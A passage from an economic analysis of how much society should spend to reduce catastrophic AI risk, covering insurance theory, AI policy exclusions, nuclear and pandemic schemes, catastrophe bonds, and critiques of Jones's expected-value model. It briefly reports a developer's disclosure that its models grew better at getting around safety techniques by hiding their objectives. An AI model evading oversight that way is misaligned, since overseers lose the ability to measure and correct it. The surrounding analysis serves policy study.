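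The categories also affect one another. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) recounts Ehrlich and Becker's finding that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so an owner with a generous policy has less reason to install sprinklers. Market insurance and self-protection, however, can be complements. If an insurer charges careful customers less, buying a policy gives them a reason to be careful. A liability policy could therefore lead an AI company to test its systems more thoroughly, and some of that testing might reduce the danger of extinction, which the policy could never cover. This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise, the company may take less care because the insurer will pay.

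*Prevention and Precaution*, a more recent survey by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, groups self-insurance and self-protection as "prevention." It reserves "precaution" for action taken while information is limited and may improve later. Most spending against an AI catastrophe is both, because it aims to reduce a danger that people may come to understand better.

### Why a more cautious person may spend less

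Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that more cautious people, who buy more insurance, do not necessarily spend more on self-protection. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives the example of a person who has 200 and faces a 65 percent chance of losing 100. Paying 30 in advance cuts that chance to 35 percent. Average final wealth is 135 with or without the payment, and some people who dislike risk will pay while others will refuse.

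The result is more striking at a slightly lower price. Suppose the units are thousands of dollars and protection costs $29,000. Paying now raises average wealth from $135,000 to $136,000, so someone who cares only about averages will pay. A more cautious person, who gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of wealth, will turn the protection down. To this person, the gamble without protection is as good as having about $127,500 for certain, while the gamble with protection is as good as having about $125,700.

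Self-protection can fail after someone has paid for it. If the loss happens anyway, a person who paid has $71,000 left, while one who did not has $100,000. Insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one, but self-protection takes the same amount from both. McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser point out in *Paying to Improve Your Chances* (1991) that spending more on it therefore makes the worst possible outcome worse, and in that sense is a way of taking risks. A person who cared only about the worst outcome would spend nothing, unless spending could remove the danger completely. In the invented case, the worst outcome is to go without for ten years and then suffer the catastrophe anyway.

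At low probabilities, however, caution usually makes people more willing to pay to reduce a risk. Suppose $1,200 would cut the chance of losing $100,000 from 2 percent to 1 percent. The payment saves $1,000 on average, so someone who looks only at averages would refuse. A cautious person would still pay, just as the homeowner pays $400 to cover an average loss of $300.

Peter describes a general result of this kind from 1999: a more risk-averse person spends more on self-protection than a less risk-averse person if the less risk-averse person would choose a probability of loss below a threshold. The threshold depends on both people's preferences, so it is hard to measure. In the first three hazard models, the probability of catastrophe is never above 10 percent, and greater caution would probably favor spending. Under Backfire it would not, because spending increases the danger. Peter also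 cites work showing that the link between caution and spending is even less predictable when protection may not work as intended.

In their literature review in *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance Demand When Indemnity is Uncertain*, Hong and Seog report that greater risk aversion always increases self-insurance, whereas the effect of ambiguity aversion on self-protection varies with the model.

### Insurance in a looser sense

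Someone who calls AI safety spending insurance could fairly object that this analysis takes the word too literally. People also call lightning rods insurance, meaning only that they accept a small, certain cost to avoid a large loss, without any pool, contract or payout.

McGuire and colleagues give this usage some support. They compare a homeowner who installs a lightning rod with a would-be fashion model who pays for an expensive portfolio of photographs. Both spend money to improve their chances, but the homeowner seems to be insuring and the model gambling, because the good outcome is more likely for the homeowner. McGuire and colleagues call such spending insurance when the probability of the good outcome is above a critical level, which depends on the people and the stakes, because the more cautious person then spends more. Below that level, the less cautious person spends more, and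 the spending is a gamble.

By this test, "insurance" is probably a reasonable name for precautionary spending if catastrophe is unlikely and the spending works as hoped. The name is least apt for the most pessimistic people. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95 percent likely and still pays for safety research is betting on an unlikely outcome, as in the portfolio model.

Even in the loose sense, "avoid" overstates what the spending does. If 1,000 societies each chose moderate spending under Middle, 990 would have been fine without it, 8 would suffer the catastrophe despite it, and 2 would escape because of it. A fire policy pays after every fire it covers, but this spending prevents the catastrophe in only 2 of the 10 societies that would otherwise suffer it.

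The comparison still holds in that a danger does not have to be likely to be worth paying to reduce, and the absence of a catastrophe does not show that the money was wasted. People often get this wrong, although few owners regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down.

The homeowner's extra $100 is harder to apply to AI catastrophe. Homeowners pay more than their average loss in dollars because losing most of what they own hurts disproportionately more than a small loss. Jones's 120 years of consumption comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. That number already reflects how badly people want to stay alive, so adding a further margin for caution would count it twice. Someone might still add to the 120 on the grounds that everyone dying together is worse than the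 same number of separate deaths, but that is a claim about the value of humanity's future, and homeowners' habits are no evidence for it.

Without the extra margin, the threshold for moderate spending stays at 0.42 percent. Under Low, where the probability is 0.1 percent, moderate spending costs about four times the average loss it prevents, which is like paying $1,250 a year to insure the $300,000 house.

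## What insurers and governments do with losses too large to pay

No insurer could pay for human extinction, and in 2026 many American insurers were also trying to avoid far smaller losses from AI. Most business policies do not mention AI, so by default they may cover harm it causes. To prevent this, an insurer writes an exclusion, a clause removing a type of loss from the policy, and files it with state regulators. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites an April news report that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests for AI exclusions. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

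Many insurers use standard policy language published by the Insurance Services Office. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the office's three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes libel, from a company's general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed going further and excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

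The exclusions for bodily injury matter most for large disasters. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, checked 14 kinds of AI risk against 8 kinds of corporate policy. Cover was available for only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited for another 9. The few losses that companies could still insure included injuries and physical damage from faulty AI, which two of the new forms exclude.

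Insurers that get approval for an exclusion will not necessarily use it. AIG has permission but told regulators it had no current plans to use it, and Jergler reports that nobody will know how widely insurers have adopted the forms until customers renew their policies. Some insurers may prefer to charge more and keep the customer. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A few specialist firms sell AI cover, up to about $25–50 million per customer.

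The companies that build AI models need large amounts of cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for new AI risks, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not pay the whole sum. Both companies have considered setting up a "captive," an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive sets money aside for claims, but much of that money comes from the business itself. Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard contract caps its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for some copyright claims.

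In the prospectus for its share sale, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company added that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). "Catastrophic" has a wider meaning here than extinction, because the warning concerns liabilities that survivors could claim.

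The warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. The warning is better evidence about the insurance market, since Anthropic has tried to buy coverage and knows what insurers offer.

### Nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics

Governments have faced uninsurable losses before. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations at any price the utilities could afford. The original scheme combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million from the federal government. Over the following decades, a pool funded by the reactor owners replaced the government's share. An accident today would set off these steps:

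1. The site's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all US power reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, this raises about $15 billion.
3. When that money runs out, the owners owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it has set no money aside, so victims bear the rest unless Congress votes to pay.

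No accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American power station, cost the insurers about $71 million in 1979. Collecting the full second layer would take more than six years, because an owner can be required to pay only about $25 million per reactor each year. Still, the arrangement gives owners a reason to watch one another, since each loses money if another owner's reactor fails.

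The terrorism program began in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to withdraw cover. The law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government shares the largest losses. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, the government pays only if the Treasury certifies that an attack was terrorism and the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the losses above that.

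For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If an attack costs it $700 million, the government pays $400 million and the insurer pays $300 million. The government charges nothing beforehand but can recover some of what it paid through a later surcharge on business policies. Once total payments reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything more, and Congress would have to decide whether anyone gets more.

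The Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism, so a trigger can depend on an official's decision as well as on what happened.

In 2017 the World Bank tried another approach for pandemics in poor countries. It sold $320 million of bonds to investors and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps. Investors received interest 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate, depending on the bond, and donor governments paid the extra. If a pandemic met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money and poor countries would receive it.

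The bonds and swaps would pay for a coronavirus outbreak only if it had lasted at least twelve weeks and its deaths, spread between countries and growth rate had all passed set levels. The World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020, but the independent firm that checked the conditions did not confirm that they had been met until mid-April, by which time more than 100,000 people had died. The bonds and swaps paid about $196 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, and the bank divided it among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

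An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 had already damaged the bonds' reputation. It killed more than 2,000 people there, but the bonds paid nothing because a payout required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Critics argued that the conditions were too complicated and the money came too late. The bonds expired in July 2020, and the World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

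These schemes are large by the standards of ordinary insurance but tiny compared with the losses from an AI catastrophe. At $10 million per death, the nuclear pool could compensate for about 1,550 deaths and the terrorism program for 10,000, while the disaster in the LEAP survey would kill some 800 million people. The nuclear and terrorism schemes also collect most of their money after a disaster, so they depend on companies and taxpayers still being able to pay.

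### Bonds for AI disasters

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes that AI developers use catastrophe bonds like the World Bank's. Catastrophe bonds usually cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep investors' money in safe assets, while the developer paid the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go toward claims against the developer. Otherwise the investors would get it back.

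The essay assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. They would want more than that to accept a risk that nobody understands well, so the essay adds another four to six times the expected loss. The yearly payment is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support roughly $350–500 million of cover. The essay suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

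Developers would therefore pay five to seven times the expected loss, compared with one and a third times for the homeowner in the fire insurance example. Most of the price would reflect the investors' discomfort, so a government could not infer the probability of disaster from it. The essay argues that a complete lack of buyers would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally stay away because they could not tell what they were betting on, or because they already owned AI shares and did not want to lose money on both at once.

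Someone must also be able to verify that the disaster has happened. A bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay sooner if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources by itself, but it is hard to know which events reliably indicate disaster. Or it could pay when AI losses across the industry reach a set total. Nobody would then have to prove whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

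The pandemic bonds had timing problems even though their trigger was based on death counts, which health agencies already collect. An AI trigger could be much harder to check. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this could make their alignment harder to measure. A trigger based on a developer's own monitoring could therefore miss the event it covers.

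An investor who dies in a human extinction loses nothing extra by having bought a catastrophe bond. Investors should therefore demand no extra return for the risk of extinction, however likely they think it is. Bond prices could reflect the risk of a power failure caused by AI without reflecting the risk of extinction.

The more promising part of the proposal is a surcharge that rises when a developer scores badly on an independent index of its safety practices. The developer would pay it before any catastrophe, so it could also reward precautions against extinction, provided the index measures them. But the sums would be small. The initial payments forecast in the essay are $50 million, while the moderate option in the invented case, one percent of American consumption, is about $200 billion a year, or 4,000 times as much.

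### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can make people careless, a drawback known as moral hazard. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance still reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses, such as inspections and lower premiums for careful customers, outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI but completed the research before joining it.

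Insurance can help most where companies would otherwise take too little care. They may do so because they could not pay for all the damage they might cause, which lawyers call being "judgment-proof." Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. They would refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the danger, even though society would gain from it. Compulsory insurance could change their minds if the insurer based the premium on the company's precautions and covered much more than the company could pay itself. A $300 million policy would make little difference because the company could already pay that much.

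Trout expects insurance to do more good against disasters that hurt outsiders than against faulty products, because customers already avoid products that harm them. Insurers' record is mixed. American fire insurers founded the association whose safety codes most state and local governments now adopt. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information. CSIS argues that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

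Trout does not expect the AI insurance market to solve these problems on its own, and prefers a narrow law requiring major developers to insure against disasters but not routine claims. Ideally, they would all use one specialized insurer that they own jointly, and no developer could meet the requirement just by setting up its own captive insurer. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut it, and its owners would have the same reason to watch one another as reactor owners do.

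An insurer would reduce the danger of extinction only through precautions that also prevented losses it might have to pay for. Protecting a powerful model from thieves probably qualifies, since a thief could use the model for an ordinary cyberattack. Research on controlling a future superintelligent system might not prevent any claims while the policy is in force.

### Charging developers in advance

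To get around this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that is correlated with an uninsurable one. The developer would pay after the smaller accident, when people could still collect the money. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work well because warning accidents might be hard to find, courts would have to guess how closely they were related to a larger disaster, and companies might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety.

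Trout proposes a compulsory government program instead. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated danger, and the government would cover the damage from a disaster. The nuclear program once charged fees for a similar promise, but based them only on a reactor's maximum power, so the fees gave owners no reason to run their plants more safely.

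A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. The terrorism program already does something similar by describing invented attacks to insurers and asking what they would cost. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

To encourage honesty, the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Experts then earn money for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

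score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose the question is whether a disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening within a year. If people expect 20 percent of the panel to say yes but 40 percent do, each "yes" scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and each "no" scores about −0.29. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so that each expects their honest answer to be more common than others predict.

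Developers would want to report a low risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee, ensuring that independent experts form a large majority, and fining companies that collude. These measures might make the answers honest, but if all the experts share a mistaken belief, they can report it sincerely and still earn high scores. Trout also calls for more tests of the method.

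The fees could pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more when many of them supported the same project. In the standard version of this idea, a project's total funding is

(√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + √*c*<sub>*n*</sub>)²,

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets nothing extra. If four developers give $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The bonus makes up for the fact that each developer has little reason to pay for research that mainly helps the others.

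Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an extinction either. But the developer pays the fee before training the model, so it can still make dangerous projects more expensive and fund prevention. For this reason, Trout also describes it as a kind of tax.

Setting the tax is difficult. Suppose a training run raised the probability of extinction by one in ten thousand. At $10 million per life, the expected loss to the United States' roughly 340 million people alone would be $340 billion, and a tax that large would probably stop the project. If the true increase were one in a million, the tax would be $3.4 billion, which the richest developers could pay. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred would therefore disagree about whether the company should train the model.

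## Expected value: how much the standard calculation supports

Governments usually decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost by comparing expected values. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the best total.

In the best-known calculation of this kind for AI, Jones concludes that the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the danger, and perhaps much more, even if it counts only people now alive. The direction of this conclusion is easier to defend than the numbers, which depend on how he counts the cost of ten years' spending and on a guess about how much the spending would reduce the danger.

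### From Covid-19 to AI

Jones starts with the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic. Since many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the 0.3 percent mortality rate of Covid-19, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount, and in a 2020 paper he and two colleagues estimated that people would have given up as much as 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

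The comparison with Covid-19 supports less annual spending than it seems to. The losses from Covid-19 were fairly brief, whereas precautionary spending on AI would continue for a decade or more. Four percent of one year's GDP, spread over ten years, is only 0.4 percent a year. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete than those of AI, and the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on mitigating and preventing it.

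Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000. That is more than American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger will arrive within 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that period comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole danger, which no known program can do. Jones therefore builds a model in which spending removes only part of it.

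### How the model works

Jones's rule, that society should keep spending until the last dollar does no more good against the danger than it would in the shops, can be written as

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*.

Here −δ′(*x*) is how much one more dollar of spending reduces the probability of extinction. Jones assumes that u′(*c*), the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption, is 1/*c*², so giving up another dollar hurts four times as much once someone has already given up half of their consumption.

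He also has to assume how the danger responds to money. If *s* is the share of GDP that society spends, the probability of extinction is

δ(*s*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−α*s*</sup>, with α = −*T* ln(1 − ξ).

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the danger without any spending, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove. ξ is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the fraction of the removable danger that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives.

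In the baseline, δ<sub>0</sub> is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and *T* is ten years. The 1 percent is a round number within a wide range of disputed forecasts. With these values, no amount of spending could reduce the risk below 0.5 percent, and each additional year's worth of GDP spent would remove half of the remaining removable risk. A life is worth 180 years of consumption today, which falls to about 120 after ten years of waiting.

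For small amounts of spending, the best share is approximately

*s* ≈ WTP − 1/(ξ*T*).

WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of removing all the danger that can be removed. In the baseline it is half of 1 percent of 120, or 0.6. The second term is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, so the formula suggests spending 40 percent of GDP. But the formula is an approximation that assumes spending is small, and 40 percent is far too high for it. The exact answer is 15.8 percent, which would reduce the danger from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

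The best amount to spend is zero if ξ*T* × WTP is less than 1. This product is 3 in the baseline. Society should spend nothing if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, which would lower the product to 0.6, or if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with random ones. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the fraction of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied ξ and *T*. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the share of runs in which the best amount was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

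These figures come from a January 2025 draft. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), keeps the Covid-19 comparison and the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. In Gilson's interview, a year after the draft, the average was still slightly above 8 percent and about a third of the runs still gave zero.

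### Ten years of safety for the price of one

This calculation has a problem with its units. In the baseline, removing all the removable danger is worth 0.6 years of consumption, while giving up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years costs 1.58 years. The spending would cost more than twice what it could gain at most, so it cannot be the best choice.

The mismatch comes from *T*. Jones includes it in α, so ten years of spending count toward safety. But he measures the value of a life in years of consumption and compares it with the share *s* of a single year's consumption, which leaves out the cost of the other nine years.

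In the baseline of Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That reduction is worth about 0.3 years of consumption, less than the year of GDP it costs. The first dollar does more good than later ones, but even it buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

With the full cost included, the approximation becomes

*s* ≈ (WTP − 1/ξ)/*T*.

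In the baseline this is (0.6 − 2)/10, which is negative, so the best amount is zero. The correction makes a large difference to the other cases Jones considers as well:

| Assumptions | Jones's best share of GDP | Best share with all ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Danger is 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the danger | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable danger | 7.2% | 0 |
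| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the 10 million simulations would also recommend spending nothing.

With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, some spending is still worthwhile if the danger is above about 2.4 percent. The median answer to most versions of the question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent, and at that level the best share to spend is 8.3 percent of GDP a year. A danger of 10 percent would justify the original 15.8 percent. The last row of the table shows that a society that cares about even one future generation should spend a substantial amount at a danger of 1 percent.

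The baseline may also be too pessimistic about small budgets. In the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Jones says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year, on safety. On his baseline curve, ten years of this would cost about $1 trillion and remove only about 1 percent of the danger, lowering a 1 percent chance of extinction to 0.99 percent. The first trillion dollars would be worth spending if it removed at least 3 percent of the danger. That seems quite possible, because the most promising projects often get funded first, but Jones's model provides no evidence for it.

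### Why the average answer is not the best budget

Even without the problem of units, averaging the best budget from each simulation does not generally give the best single budget for a government that does not know which simulation is right. The 8.1 percent is therefore not necessarily what such a government should spend.

In the invented case, the best options under Low, Middle, High and Backfire are to spend 0, 1, 5 and 0 percent of consumption, an average of 1.5 percent. Yet if the four models are equally likely, the large option (5 percent) has a lower expected loss than the moderate option (1 percent). Spending 5 percent when Low is true wastes less than half a year of consumption, while spending nothing when High is true loses an extra five and a half years of consumption. The average of the four percentages does not reflect how much worse the second mistake is.

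The same thing happens in Jones's model if the government is unsure how well spending works. Suppose every value of ξ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the danger is 10 percent and half of it is removable. After ten years of spending a share *s*, the fraction of the removable danger that remains is (1 − ξ)<sup>10*s*</sup>. The average of this fraction over all values of ξ is 1/(1 + 10*s*).

Removing all the removable danger would be worth 6.1 years of consumption, so the expected gain is 6.1 × (1 − 1/(1 + 10*s*)). A little more spending adds to this gain at a rate of 61/(1 + 10*s*)², and its cost in lost satisfaction rises at a rate of 10/(1 − *s*)². The best share makes the two rates equal:

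((1 + 10*s*)/(1 − *s*))² = 6.1.

Taking square roots gives 1 + 10*s* = 2.47(1 − *s*), so *s* is about 11.8 percent. Jones's own accounting leads to the same equation with a danger of 1 percent, because he counts the cost of only one year.

If the government instead calculated the best share for each value of ξ and averaged them, it would get about 10.7 percent. That is how much it would spend on average if it could learn ξ before paying. If it assumed that ξ was one half, it would spend 15.8 percent, which is too much. When spending works very well, the first few percent of GDP remove most of the removable danger, and when it works badly, extra money achieves little. Extra spending does the most good between these extremes, so a government that considers only the middle value overestimates what its last dollars will do.

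### Two other calculations

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also conclude that society should spend far more on AI safety, but their question is how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to remove the danger completely. Unlike Jones, they also consider an AI that is safe at first but becomes dangerous later, perhaps because it cannot correct its goals when circumstances change.

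Growiec and Prettner's planner is cautious because extra wealth brings less and less satisfaction. In one version, satisfaction is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. Someone at ten times that level has a satisfaction of 0.9, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 1. In a single gamble between infinite wealth and extinction, this person would accept at most a 10 percent chance of extinction. If satisfaction had no upper limit, the person might accept a much larger risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer the version with a limit because it fits most estimates of how people behave. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might refuse to develop the most powerful AI unless the danger could be reduced to zero.

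But what people would pay for complete safety is only an upper limit on what they should pay for a program that offers less. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley come closer to a real budget by listing measures that the United States could fund for less than $400 billion over ten years. These measures would reduce the danger from nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, even if humanity survives.

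Shulman and Thornley assume that the measures would lower the probability of such an event by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefits come later than the costs, they discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. On these cautious assumptions, the benefits are about 1.6 times the costs. On less cautious ones, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in the probability, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

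This is a stronger argument than Jones's for a modest program, since the measures would be worth their cost if they prevented a catastrophe in only about one in 1,600 possible futures. But it offers little support for spending 1 percent of GDP on AI, which is more than $310 billion a year. Most of the program's money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year. The 0.1-point reduction is also the writers' own judgment, which they defend as a low bar.

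### How much safety money can buy

All these calculations depend on what the spending achieves. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) is an online post about Jones's paper. One reader of the post asked how much Jones had assumed each dollar would reduce the danger. The reader thought reducing the danger was hard, and pointed out that many people who work on it accuse one another of making it worse. Anyone who shares this worry should give some weight to Backfire.

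Growiec and Prettner's description of how a catastrophe could happen also suggests that good research may have a limited effect. In their account, someone first has to build an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people (probability *p*<sub>1</sub>), and it has to take over important decisions (*p*<sub>2</sub>). Catastrophe follows if its goals are wrong from the start (*p*<sub>3</sub>), or if they are right at first but it cannot correct them later (*p*<sub>4</sub>). The total probability is

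*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub>.

If each of the four probabilities is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent. If research then halves the chance that the goals are wrong from the start, the total falls only to about 16 percent, a reduction of about a sixth, because some of the systems that begin with the right goals go wrong later. The 50 percent figures are illustrations, but with other figures too, halving the chance of one route to disaster would cut the total by less than half as long as there is another route.

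Lashkari raises a different difficulty, that safety spending may not be separate from AI development. In Jones's model, society spends part of its income on safety while AI continues to develop as before. But Lashkari notes that most of the proposals in a well-known 2024 paper on managing extreme AI risks would also affect how AI develops, and so could delay its benefits.

Earlier work by Jones shows how much this could matter, by asking what chance of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. The answer was as high as 33 percent if extra wealth loses its appeal only slowly, and 2 percent or less if it loses its appeal faster. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even fairly cautious people should accept a risk of about 25 percent, since they would otherwise be more likely to die of something else. Slowing AI down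 could therefore sacrifice very little or a great deal, depending on whether it would delay medical advances, and a government can't work out which from the cost of a research grant.

### Whether extinction is worth the sum of the deaths

The $10 million value of a life comes mostly from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. Such a job raises one person's risk of death slightly, often by about 1 in 10,000, while everyone else is safe. To apply the figure to extinction, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

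Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity should be more averse to extinction than individuals are to death, because other people can still have children after one person dies, but nobody can after extinction. Lashkari asks whether the two are equivalent but doesn't give an answer.

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) uses asteroids to test what governments are willing to pay. She notes that a large asteroid, like AI, could kill everyone, and that a country that deflects one also protects the rest of the world. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of the larger objects that pass near the Earth, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

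Chevalier estimates that without these efforts, the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a large part of it would be about 2.4 in a million each year. She guesses that the program has halved this. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million and saves about 4,000 American lives on average. Chevalier puts the cost at a generous $3 billion, so the government has paid roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million.

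By this measure, the United States values protection from asteroids at a tenth of the value Jones's method would give. The true gap may be larger, because Chevalier counts only ten years of benefits from a reduction she describes as permanent. It could be smaller if the 2022 test worked better than anyone expected when Congress funded it.

Low spending could be a mistake, so it doesn't prove that extinction matters less than Jones assumes. Only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defense, but voters find it hard to judge whether a budget is large enough for such an unlikely event. Other countries also have a reason to let the United States pay, because the roughly 96 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere would benefit from its asteroid defenses without contributing.

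The asteroid program is therefore better evidence of what governments will do than of what they should do. It may even be too optimistic a guide to what they will do about AI, because deflecting an asteroid is a well-defined task and nobody profits from making an impact more likely. Chevalier warns that if rich countries accept costly limits on AI, others may respond by taking more risks.

### What the rule recommends in the invented case

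A government that wants to use expected value in the invented case has to decide how likely each of the four hazard models is. It then multiplies the expected loss in each column by that weight and adds the results. The table shows three possible sets of weights, with losses in years of present consumption:

| Weights on Low, Middle, High and Backfire | Nothing | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
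| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 6.33 | 5.88 | **5.47** |
| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 0.89 | **0.84** | 1.02 |
| 90%, 8%, 1%, 1% | **0.44** | 0.48 | 0.79 |

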